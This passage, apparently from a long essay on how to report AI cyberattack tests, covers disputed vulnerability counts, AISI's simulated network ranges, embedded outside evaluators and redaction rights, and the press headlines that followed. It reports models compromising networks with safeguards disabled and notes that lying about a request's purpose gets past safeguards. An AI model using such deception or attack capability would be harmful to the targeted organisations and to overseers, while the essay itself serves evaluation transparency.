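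The number of confirmed flaws is somewhere in between, but the ledger's stages don't show exactly where. Poireault described the 5,276 remaining findings as validated, but removing duplicates and withdrawn findings does not confirm the rest. VulnCheck also found 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the CVE catalogue, the standard public list of known flaws. This is probably the best available count of publicly disclosed flaws. It is twice the number marked fixed, and one reason may be that Anthropic updates the ledger only occasionally, in large batches.

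Even 442 leaves out some of the programme's results, because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco also search their own software, and flaws that they fix quietly don't appear in the ledger. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the review with Anthropic's own figures and concluded that some of the criticism misread Anthropic's figures.

Anthropic reports that 94.2% of its findings are "true positives", meaning real flaws. VulnCheck doubts this, partly because of results from the code library curl, whose maintainers had decided on 25 of 34 reports. They had confirmed six of the 25 (24%), all as low-severity flaws, and rejected the other 19.

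The two percentages may not conflict. Anthropic has begun sending unverified reports to maintainers who ask for them, and a rate based on findings its reviewers had checked would not apply to those reports. Curl is also an unusual test, since earlier audits have probably left few flaws to find. Anyone publishing a true-positive rate should state how many findings it is based on, who checked them and how the reviewers chose which ones to check. If they began with the most convincing findings, the rate will overstate how many of the rest are real.

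Duplicates raise the same scoring problem as the unprotected backup. Between 8 September and 2 November, their number in the ledger rose from 2 to more than 1,600. If a duplicate is a real flaw that somebody else reported first, it is still evidence that the model can find flaws, but the model's report gave defenders no additional help. It can therefore count as a success in a test of capability, but should not count as one when assessing the programme's benefits.

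Over the same eight weeks, Anthropic added 11,813 findings to the ledger and marked only 15 more as fixed. VulnCheck called the figures damning. They are good evidence that people can't review and repair flaws as fast as the models report them, but weak evidence of how well the models find flaws. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities and Anthropic sells the models, so both have an interest in how people interpret the figures.

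### Cooling Tower and the meaning of a failure

Mythos Preview's failure on AISI's Cooling Tower range in April 2026 is weak evidence about how well it can attack industrial systems, because it stalled on the office computers that come first and never attempted the industrial part. A headline that AI had failed to hack an industrial plant would have been accurate but misleading.

The same version of the model took over the simulated corporate network in The Last Ones three times, so the stall did not show that it was bad at attacking office networks in general either. Something about the office section of Cooling Tower must have been harder for it, or the runs were unlucky.

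For a range with two parts, the overall success rate is the share of runs that reach the second part multiplied by the share of those runs that finish it. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs. Its success rate on the second, industrial part was 100% if only those three runs reached it, but 30% if all ten did. Someone defending a power station after attackers have entered its office network would want to know which. Testers can publish how many runs reached each part. They can also start some runs inside the industrial part, provided they report those runs separately.

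A run can also fail because the model refused, used up its tokens or lost access to a tool it needed. If the prompt mistakenly rules out the intended route, as it did in some of AISI's July runs, the model may have failed only because it followed the prompt. Testers should have a human expert complete the range under the same rules to make sure the task is possible.

The report should describe each failed run in a line, such as "Run 4 reached the office file server after six hours, then repeated the same scan until it ran out of tokens." That failure is fairly good evidence of a weakness in planning. If the model had instead been making steady progress when its tokens ran out, a larger budget might have changed the result.

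### Whether outside judges solve the problem

An outside judge has less reason than a developer to favour a convenient verdict, but may know less about the test. GAO used products anyone could use, so it needed no permission from the AI companies and could publish a verdict they disliked. But this approach can't show what a model would do with its safeguards off, and it can make the result hard for others to check. Mascaro reported that Anthropic told GAO it could not verify the findings, although it accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request.

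VulnCheck needed no special access either, but it depended on Anthropic to publish and update the ledger. Its separate search of public records reduced that dependence and found flaws that the ledger did not yet list as fixed.

Testing an unreleased model, or one without safeguards, usually requires the developer's cooperation, so the developer decides who gets access, when and for how long. An evaluator who hopes to test the next model has a reason to be lenient about a disputed run, even if nobody asks for leniency. Contractors may also want to keep a paying client. Government institutes don't rely on such fees, but they still need access. These incentives are a reason to disclose who paid the judges and whether they expect to work with the developer again, though they are not evidence that any evaluator has softened a verdict.

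Developers could reduce the problem by separating the judging from the testing. People with access to the model would run the test, then give the complete logs to judges who don't need access and don't know which model they are assessing. The judges would apply a criterion written before the test. They would still have to trust that the logs were complete, and some logs would be too dangerous to share widely.

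Outside judges can also have interests of their own, because alarming and dismissive verdicts both attract attention. Even independent judges need a precise criterion. Two bomb experts with no connection to any AI company could still mean different things by "viable".

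## Publishing the result: withheld details, redaction rights and the summary sentence

A full record of an attack test would help attackers, so the report's author can't publish all of it. Some details have to stay private for years, but others can be published once a software maker has fixed a flaw.

| What to withhold | What the author can still publish | When to release the rest |
|---|---|---|
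| Attack code, and prompts that make attacks much more effective | The kind of attack, how often it worked and how long it took | Perhaps never |
| Flaws that nobody has fixed | The number of flaws, how serious they are and what kind of software has them | After users have had time to install the fix |
| Test tasks and their answers | The number of tasks, the scoring method and a retired example | When testers stop using the test |

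Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* can help authors decide which findings to delay. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives developers advance notice of a security vulnerability in an AI system if criminals could soon exploit it and a specific fix is feasible. It treats most problems with a model's behaviour differently. By the same reasoning, an author should withhold a browser flaw that a model has found until the browser's maker fixes it. Unpatched flaws are not a good reason to withhold the model's success rate at finding them, because the rate itself has no fix to wait for.

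The author can also publish a hash of the withheld file, a short code computed from its contents that changes if even one character does. When the author later releases the file, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the file hasn't changed. This shows that the testers recorded the finding when they said they did, but not that it was correct.

Companies also withhold details for commercial reasons. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. A report should give the reason for each omission, because a company could otherwise cite security when it is protecting a trade secret.

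### Having an outsider check what is missing

In STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers show withheld details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. They flag the criteria where they think this is most likely to be necessary. Developers can do the same for other criteria if they reasonably believe that publishing a detail would be against the public interest.

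A statement such as "We have reviewed the withheld material" is almost useless, because the reviewer might have disagreed with all of it. A hypothetical statement could be much more specific:

> We read the logs of all 12 runs and learned the names of both products. Both had their standard protections on. We agree that the model succeeded in four runs. We did not repeat the test, and the developer chose which files to show us.

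Good wording can't remove the weakness described in the last sentence, which is that the developer decides both what is too sensitive to publish and what the reviewer sees. The reviewer may therefore never learn about a file that would change the conclusion.

The reviewer may also be too close to the developer. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that METR had too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. Gyges quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff had "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shared a research centre with some of them. Gyges wrote that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

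Two months later, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This public disagreement is some evidence against the charge that METR is too close to Anthropic. It doesn't resolve the concern about authority, since a company could still end the arrangement after an unwelcome review.

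### Who could change or stop the report

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed terms for outside evaluators to work inside the company. The evaluators mainly study how much AI speeds up research and whether models act against their developers' intentions, but the same terms would matter just as much for a test of attack capability.

Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require narrow redactions.

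Redactions can remove a great deal even when a company has no veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a redaction summary. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but readers still have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

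On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Transluce published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz (2026) quoted Apollo's in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

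| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo will publish two reports | Transluce has editorial control, but cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Possible redactions | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
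| What the evaluator can disclose about them | Whether Anthropic made any, and whether findings depended significantly on what it removed | How they affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them | Whether they meaningfully affected the conclusions |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is in effect a veto over one kind of finding. It would seriously restrict attack-capability tests, because a company's strongest model may be internal at first, as Mythos Preview was. OpenAI's board-level safety committee will receive Transluce's full findings and has the influence to act on them, but defenders elsewhere would learn nothing from that.

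Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This prevents Apollo from reporting an employee's mistake as fact, but it lets OpenAI block an accurate account that only an employee could give. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

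*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. This right has already been useful. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported Apollo's account that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which could leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding. If Apollo publishes an inconclusive report next year, readers will know that limited access may be the reason.

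Many researchers thought OpenAI's programme fell far short of the "employee level" access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but agreed with this criticism. He also thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. A report should therefore describe what each outside group did and for whom, rather than call them all independent assessors.

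Reports should also record any delay before publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication. That makes sense for a flaw that is being fixed, but a long delay in publishing a success rate could mean that the report comes out only after the company has released the model. Evaluators can agree on a maximum delay in advance and include in the report the dates they sent the company a draft and published the final version.

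Every report on an attack-capability test could begin with a short statement about redactions, like the one in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies. METR wrote that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. An outside tester might write, "The developer removed two product names and part of the prompt. Our conclusion does not depend on them. The developer could not have stopped publication." In-house testers should write a statement too, naming the managers or lawyers who could have changed the text.

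### The exercise whose report never came out

In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days testing AI systems at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security, and found 139 ways to make the systems misbehave. WIRED revealed in 2025 that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had never published the finished report. According to The Decoder's summary of WIRED's story, several people familiar with the matter said officials had held the report back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said it had been "very difficult" to release similar studies even under President Biden. NIST declined to comment.

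Some of the findings came out in an October 2025 paper, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, which covers the design and results of the exercise but refers only to an "undisclosed U.S. government partner". A year is a long delay for a test of AI products, since companies may have replaced or changed them by then. The Trump administration had called for this kind of red-teaming in its July 2025 AI action plan, so its officials could have used the report.

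News stories repeated the figure of 139 without the report that would have explained it. The figure came from a test of safeguards, so it does not measure how well the systems could carry out attacks. It also does not show how serious the failures were, how many were variations on one trick, or how many attempts the researchers made.

Leaving some tests unpublished also distorts the published success rate, even when every published result is accurate. Suppose many institutes each make ten runs with a model that succeeds 10% of the time. Each institute has a 35% chance of seeing no successes. The published success rate will average about 15% if institutes publish only when the model succeeds at least once, and will be 0% if they publish only when it never succeeds.

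Testers can make a missing report easier to notice by announcing the test before it starts and giving a publication date. They needn't name an unreleased model. If they decide not to publish, they can at least say so and give the reason.

### Writing the headline sentence

In 2025, METR found that experienced software developers worked more slowly when they could use AI tools, a result it expected people to misread. The developers had expected AI to speed them up, and METR had stronger evidence for this mistake than for the size of the slowdown. METR (2025) explained that it considered leading with the mistake but decided against it because the slowdown was a real, measured effect, and playing it down could have misled people if METR's own views about AI were wrong.

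METR led with the slowdown and put as much context as it could into the title and subtitle of its main chart, because it expected people to share the chart alone. It had learned from an earlier study of how long a task AI can complete. Many people thought that result applied to all tasks, but METR meant only software tasks that a program can score. The paper discussed this limit at length, but METR later wished the blog post had been clearer.

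METR also argued that evaluators should write short summaries of their own results, since other people will summarize them anyway and may know less. For an attack-capability test, the headline sentence should state the model, what it did, how often it did it, and the condition that helped it most. The limits statement beside it should correct the most likely misreading. A general warning that "results may not reflect real-world conditions" is uninformative because it could apply to any test.

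| What people may wrongly conclude | Limits statement |
|---|---|
| The model could take over a well-defended company | "Nobody defended the network, so we do not know whether the model could take over one with a security team." |
| Anyone can use the model this way | "We turned off safeguards that are on in the public version." |
| The model found the flaws itself | "We told the model where the flaws were." |
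| The model can't carry out the attack | "The model was still making progress when it reached our token limit." |

A sentence can be accurate and still mislead when a result is close to a threshold. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though the pace had not yet doubled. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

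The same problem could arise in an attack-capability test with a 50% threshold. If a model succeeds in 49 of 100 runs, its success rate is below the threshold, but the 95% interval runs from about 39% to 59%. The headline sentence should give the 49% and describe it as close to the threshold.

### One announcement, written twice

Suppose a developer has tested an invented model called Heron 2. A poor announcement might read:

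> Heron 2 hacks corporate network without human help
>
> Heron 2 has become the first AI model to break into a company network by itself. Independent experts have confirmed this breakthrough. For security reasons, we cannot share further details.

A good announcement of the same test could read:

> We gave an early version of Heron 2 an employee's password and told it to take over a simulated network of 20 computers. It succeeded in 4 of 12 runs, each limited to 50 million tokens, without human help. Nobody defended the network, so we do not know whether Heron 2 could take over one with a security team. We turned off safeguards that will be on in the public version. We defined success before the first run, and a security company that we paid read all 12 logs and agreed with our verdicts. We have withheld the attack code and the name of a product with an unfixed flaw, but the company saw both.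 It wrote its own statement, which we could not change. We ran the test from 4 to 15 May and will add a note here if we test a newer version.

The good headline is only five words longer. The developer might still prefer the poor one, because it makes Heron 2 sound more impressive and omits eight failures. The word "first" is also risky, because other developers may have had the same result without publishing it. The full report would still need details such as the prompt and the cost, but someone who read only the good headline would have a fairly accurate idea of what happened.

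### Leaks, corrections and newer models

Testers should write the headline sentence and limits statement as soon as they have a result, even if they don't plan to publish for months. They can then include both on every internal slide that shows the result, and publish them quickly if it leaks. Outside evaluators should get the developer's permission in advance to correct a leaked or misquoted figure. Otherwise, a confidentiality agreement could prevent them from responding, much as secrecy prevented Joint Forces Command from responding after Millennium Challenge.

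When a report changes, readers need to see how. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, then updated its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make. It kept both versions of the review online, each with an appendix describing the differences. An author who corrects a success rate should also update the chart and the headline, since many people won't open the appendix.

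An accurate report can become misleading when a newer model is released. The date and model version should therefore appear near the result, and any claim that a model is the best should include "as of" and a date. If a newer version does better, the author can add a note at the top of the old report and leave the original figures in place for comparison.

### Was Mythos overhyped?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a leap in the ability to find and exploit software flaws. Sceptics said the company was exaggerating. Some pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its release had not led to a catastrophe.

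Both sides had reasons to exaggerate. Anthropic sells its models, and a reputation for unusual power may attract customers. Competitors and security companies may benefit if Mythos looks ordinary. A developer can also have reasons to understate a model's abilities, for example if a higher score would delay its release. Readers can't tell who was right from these incentives, because they could bias claims in either direction.

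Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and reached different conclusions about the two skills. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well models exploit flaws. The version of Mythos Preview that partners received in April was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap a little, but Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting flaws, so the sceptics were probably wrong about that.

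Skeptics of Mythos Preview had a stronger case about its ability to find flaws. Mozilla compared the model to elite security researchers, but added that the model had not found any entirely new kinds of flaw. The lead maintainer of curl saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. Epoch AI thought its advantage might lie more in raising fewer false alarms and judging the severity of flaws better. That could still matter a great deal, because people have to check what the model reports.

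The lack of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5's release is weak evidence about whether the model can carry out serious attacks. A model may have that ability without anyone using it, or its safeguards may stop those who try.

Better disclosure could have resolved much of the dispute. Naming the model version beside every score would have helped, because the early Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5 and the April version was not. Some benchmarks were also so easy that they could not separate the models. Reports could have shown this by giving the highest score realistically possible.

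Epoch AI had no figures on spending, so it could not separate the effect of a better model from the effect of more searching. Anthropic or its partners could have run an older model on the same code with the same budget and published both results.

Differences in scoring also made the evidence harder to combine. On most benchmarks, Epoch AI used the average success rate for a single attempt, but OpenAI reported whether a model had solved each of its cyber ranges at least once in 16 attempts, a much easier standard. AISI had not reported the average number of steps Mythos Preview completed on Cooling Tower, so Epoch AI had to leave that result out of its index.

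Epoch AI published its review on 11 June, two days after Anthropic released Mythos 5. Epoch AI expected its conclusions to apply to the new model too, but most of the evidence came from the old one.

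## A worked example: the UK Zero Energy test of December 2026

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from testing three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. These results are a good case for trying out the disclosures because AISI reported many of the conditions that testers often leave out, including a mistake of its own that made the test easier.

### How AISI built and ran the range

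Zero Energy simulates the computer network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to the abstract of AISI's paper *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the test measured whether models could find and exploit a route through the network on their own. The designers had worked out in advance how someone might attack the network, experts had reviewed its security, and nobody had planted a way in.

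AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range. Constantin reported that AISI worked with the security company SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on cyber defence, reviewed the design.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test conditions in detail. The network had automated security controls, but no security team watched it or responded to attacks. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, kept them off the internet and gave them no human help.

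A configuration error let the models reach more of the company's internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. The models had no passwords, but AISI concluded that they had effectively begun in the position of an attacker who already had a foothold.

AISI counted a run as solved if the model compromised the network. It did not specify in the post's introduction or the abstract what the model had to reach, such as a particular file or an administrator's account.

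### The results

| Model | Runs solved | Median time per solve | Median cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed (an infrastructure fault ended a twelfth) | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, roughly a third of the median in both time and money.

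AISI wrote that both Astra models did "original and experimental security research". They formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before.

Shorter tests had shown little sign of such a large gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successors. On Irregular's single-skill tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% in simulated network attacks and GPT-6 Astra averaged 100%. A small difference can grow over a long attack. A model that succeeds at 94% of steps and can't retry the ones it fails will complete 30 steps in a row about 16% of the time. Real models can often retry, so this explains at most part of the gap.

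The two models scored 51% and 52% on Irregular's tasks about evading detection. Zero Energy did not test evasion, so its results are not evidence that the newer models are better able to evade detection.

The results also can't be used to rank OpenAI's models against other companies' models, because AISI has not yet tested those on this range. They don't measure progress since Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in April either, because Zero Energy is significantly harder and AISI could not quantify the difference.

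### The completed disclosure form

The form below draws on the introduction to AISI's post, the abstract of its paper, and journalists' reports on the rest of both. Few people who read a news story will read further than these sources. "Missing" means none of them included the item, though AISI's full paper may.

| Group | Item | What readers learned | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Purpose | To see whether models could find and exploit a route by themselves | Disclosed |
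| Rules | Instructions | A high-level goal, but not the prompt | Partly disclosed |
| Rules | Network | An invented research company, smaller than most, with no cloud systems or real users, but not the number of machines | Partly disclosed |
| Rules | Defenders | Automated controls, but no security team responding | Disclosed |
| Rules | Alarms the models set off | – | Missing |
| Rules | Planted route | None | Disclosed |
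| Rules | Result that would count against the capability | – | Missing |
| Resources | Number of runs | 12 for each Astra model, but no number for GPT-5.6 Sol | Partly disclosed |
| Resources | Limit on tokens or time per run | – | Missing |
| Resources | Time and cost | Fastest run and medians | Disclosed |
| Resources | Scaffold and tools | – | Missing |
| Resources | Human help | None | Disclosed |
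| Resources | Time a human expert would need | – | Missing |
| Access | Starting access | Internal systems, through a configuration error, but no passwords | Disclosed |
| Access | Effect of the error on the result | – | Missing |
| Access | Model version | Pre-release GPT-6.2 Astra, tested 10–13 November | Disclosed |
| Access | Safeguards | Cyber safeguards off | Disclosed |
| Access | Internet | None | Disclosed |
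| Access | What the testers could see, such as the models' reasoning | – | Missing |
| Adjudication | What counted as solving | Compromising the network, but not the exact end point | Partly disclosed |
| Adjudication | Who judged each run | – | Missing |
| Adjudication | Lost runs | One GPT-6 Astra run, because of an unrelated fault | Disclosed |
| Adjudication | Interests of those involved | The names of the organisations, but not who paid whom or their other ties | Partly disclosed |
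| Adjudication | Who could change the report | – | Missing |

The most important missing detail is whether the models used the systems that the configuration error exposed. AISI did report the error in its first account of the test, whereas Joint Forces Command took five weeks to explain publicly why its simulated ships had been in the wrong place. If the models didn't use the exposed systems, the error made little difference. If every successful attack went through them, AISI showed only that the models could compromise a network containing a serious mistake, which would still be useful to know because real companies make such mistakes too.

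AISI could find out by fixing the error and running GPT-6.2 Astra again. Five more runs at the median cost would come to about $840 in model fees. AISI plans a more thorough approach for the next version of the range, which will have two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside.

The lack of a stated limit on tokens or time affects how readers should interpret GPT-5.6 Sol's failure. AISI noted that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Reporting how each of the model's runs ended would help readers judge how likely that was.

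SpecterOps also has a connection to OpenAI. It announced in *Secure your AI Enterprise* that it was among the first participants in OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, through which it uses an OpenAI model in its research. Nothing suggests that this influenced the range, and SpecterOps was a sensible choice of partner because it studies attacks on networks. But the harder the range appears, the more impressive OpenAI's models look, so the report should disclose the connection.

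Because AISI was testing a pre-release model, readers should also know whether OpenAI saw the report before publication and whether it could ask for changes.

### Does the result support OpenAI's "Critical" rating?

OpenAI had already rated both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, and AISI said its results supported that rating. A model meets OpenAI's definition of "Critical" if it can devise and carry out new end-to-end attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

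The test is good evidence that the models meet part of this definition. Nobody had planted a route, so the models had to work out a strategy, and they had no human help. The test is weaker evidence that they can carry out an attack from end to end, because they started with access to internal systems and didn't have to break in from the internet.

It is also unclear whether the network was "hardened" in the sense OpenAI intended. Zero Energy followed many standard defensive practices, more than many real companies do. But without a list of its protections, readers can't compare it with the fully hardened targets on which GPT-6 Astra had no success in Irregular's tests.

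### What twelve successes in twelve runs can support

Twelve successes in twelve runs do not establish a success rate of 100%. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of twelve successes in a row is p¹². The lower end of the exact two-sided 95% interval is the value of p that makes this chance 2.5%:

p = 0.025^(1/12) ≈ 0.74

GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this range, under these conditions, is therefore likely to be at least 74%. A one-sided bound would instead give 78%, so a report should state which method it used.

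| Result | Exact two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra, leaving out the lost run, 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra, counting the lost run as a failure, 11 of 12 | 62% to 99.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, if it had 12 attempts | 0% to 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, if it had only 3 attempts | 0% to 71% |

The lost run should have little effect on anyone's assessment of GPT-6 Astra. The model's typical run was almost three times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's, so faults unrelated to its skill had more time to occur.

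The missing number of attempts matters more for GPT-5.6 Sol. If it had only three, it might still be able to solve the range more than half the time. The number matters much less for the comparison with GPT-6.2 Astra, because even if Sol had only three attempts, two equally good models would produce a split this clean by chance only about 0.2% of the time.

These intervals don't account for changes in the test conditions. If the models could not have succeeded without the configuration error, their success rate on the network AISI meant to build could be zero. The 74% also doesn't apply to other companies' networks, because all twelve runs used the same network.

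Uncertainty about the success rate hardly affects the cost of an attack like this. At a 74% success rate, an attacker would need about 1.4 runs per success, so the fees would still be only a few hundred dollars. A security team could make a much bigger difference, because an attacker caught on the first attempt may not be able to try again.

### How six articles reported it

The table compares the headlines and short summaries of six articles: those by Constantin and Thesis9; Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026), published by Engadget; EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026); Benchmark.pl's Polish article *ChatGPT złamał brytyjskie zabezpieczenia w 5 godzin. Eksperci budowali je miesiącami* (2026); and Antipov's Russian article *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон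 AISI* (2026). The sample is small and hand-picked, so it can't show how the press in general covered the test.

| Article | Headline, in English (some shortened) | Conditions kept in the headline or summary |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark.pl | "ChatGPT broke British security in 5 hours. Experts spent months building it" | It was a test (summary only) |
| Shanklin | "OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours" | It was a test |
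| EconoTimes | The model "Completes All 12 Tests" on AISI's hardest range | It was a test; a fault ended one of GPT-6 Astra's runs |
| Antipov | "Twelve attempts, twelve successes. GPT-6.2 passed AISI's hardest cyber range" | It was a test; 12 runs; five hours was the fastest |
| Constantin | The model "beat the UK's hardest AI hacking test in five hours" | It was a test; 12 runs; safeguards off |
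| Thesis9 | "Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?" | It was a test; 12 runs; safeguards off |

None of the six mentioned the missing security team or the head start in the headline or summary. Thesis9 put both in its opening paragraph, along with the disabled safeguards. Antipov covered all three in the fifth paragraph, and EconoTimes in the fifth and sixth. Someone who read only the first paragraph of either of those two articles would not have known that the models started with internal access.

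Benchmark.pl's headline is the least accurate. AISI tested a pre-release model with its cyber safeguards off, but the headline names ChatGPT, a product that the public uses with safeguards on. The target was an invented company, but "British security" suggests a real institution, or even the country's defences. The five-hour figure comes from the fastest of twelve runs.

The contrast between months of building and hours of solving, which Antipov also opened with, is misleading too. As Thesis9 pointed out, it compares the time needed to build a test with the time needed to pass it. A teacher may spend weeks writing an exam that students finish in three hours, but this doesn't show that the students think faster. A fair comparison would need the time human experts take to compromise the same network from the same starting point.

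EconoTimes made a different mistake when it described twelve runs of one test as "12 tests". Readers could easily think that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten twelve different networks, which would be much stronger evidence about companies in general. EconoTimes also wrote that neither model "obtained" login credentials. AISI meant that the models started without any, and a model that compromises a network may well collect passwords in the process.

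Some writers emphasised AISI's surprise. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had written that AISI expected the range "to hold for a lot longer", and Shanklin used part of this remark as the summary. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) took a similar angle. The surprise is good evidence that AISI's forecasts were too low, but weaker evidence of how dangerous the models are, because it depends on AISI's expectations as well as the models' performance.

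The title of an official response can also be stronger than its text. The NCSC called its response *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. But according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC cautioned that the results were not proof that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation. It considered it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks, particularly those that don't meet official security standards, and thought such attacks would probably be detectable.

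This judgement goes beyond the test results but is reasonable. A model that can get through an expert-reviewed network can probably get through many unreviewed ones. The NCSC did not estimate the proportion, and could not have done so from one simulated network.

### The strongest accurate sentence

The evidence supports this claim:

GPT-6.2 Astra compromised AISI's hardest simulated company network in all 12 runs, without human help or a planted route. However, its safeguards were off, a configuration error gave it access to internal systems, and no security team responded.

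This is almost 40 words, which is too long for a headline. A shorter version is "AI model beats UK's hardest simulated network, with no defenders responding". It is about as short as the headlines in the table, and it keeps the condition most likely to change what a company should conclude, which is that no defenders responded.

The full sentence keeps readers from concluding that "ChatGPT can break into any British company in five hours." That would be an overstatement, because AISI did not test the public ChatGPT product, a real company or a break-in from outside, and most runs took much longer than five hours.

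It also rules out the understatement "GPT-6.2 Astra got lucky on a toy network by following a trail that the testers had left." AISI left no deliberate trail, and experts had reviewed the network's security. Luck is a poor explanation because a model with a 50% success rate would have only a 1 in 4,096 chance of solving all twelve runs.

AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", and anyone using the sentence should also keep this in mind. The models may be able to do more than the test showed, such as getting in from outside or avoiding a security team, but Zero Energy did not test whether they can.

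### A checklist for the next result

A journalist or official can work through these questions in a few minutes. If an answer is missing, it is best to ask the testers, and next best to tell readers that the answer is unknown.

1. Which version of the model did the testers use, and were its safeguards on? Don't name a consumer product unless they tested that product.
2. What was the target? If it was a simulation, put that in the headline.
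3. What did the model have at the start? If it was already inside the network, don't write that it "broke in".
4. Who or what could have stopped it? Automated controls and a security team are different defences.
5. How many runs were there, and on how many different networks? Don't call twelve runs twelve tests.
6. Is the time or cost typical, or does it come from the best run? Use the median if there is one.
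7. What counted as success, who decided, and did they leave out any runs?
8. Did anything go wrong during the test, and did the testers check whether it affected the result?
9. Who built the target and judged the runs, and do they have ties to the developer?
10. Which condition would change the conclusion most if it were different? Put that one in the same sentence as the result.
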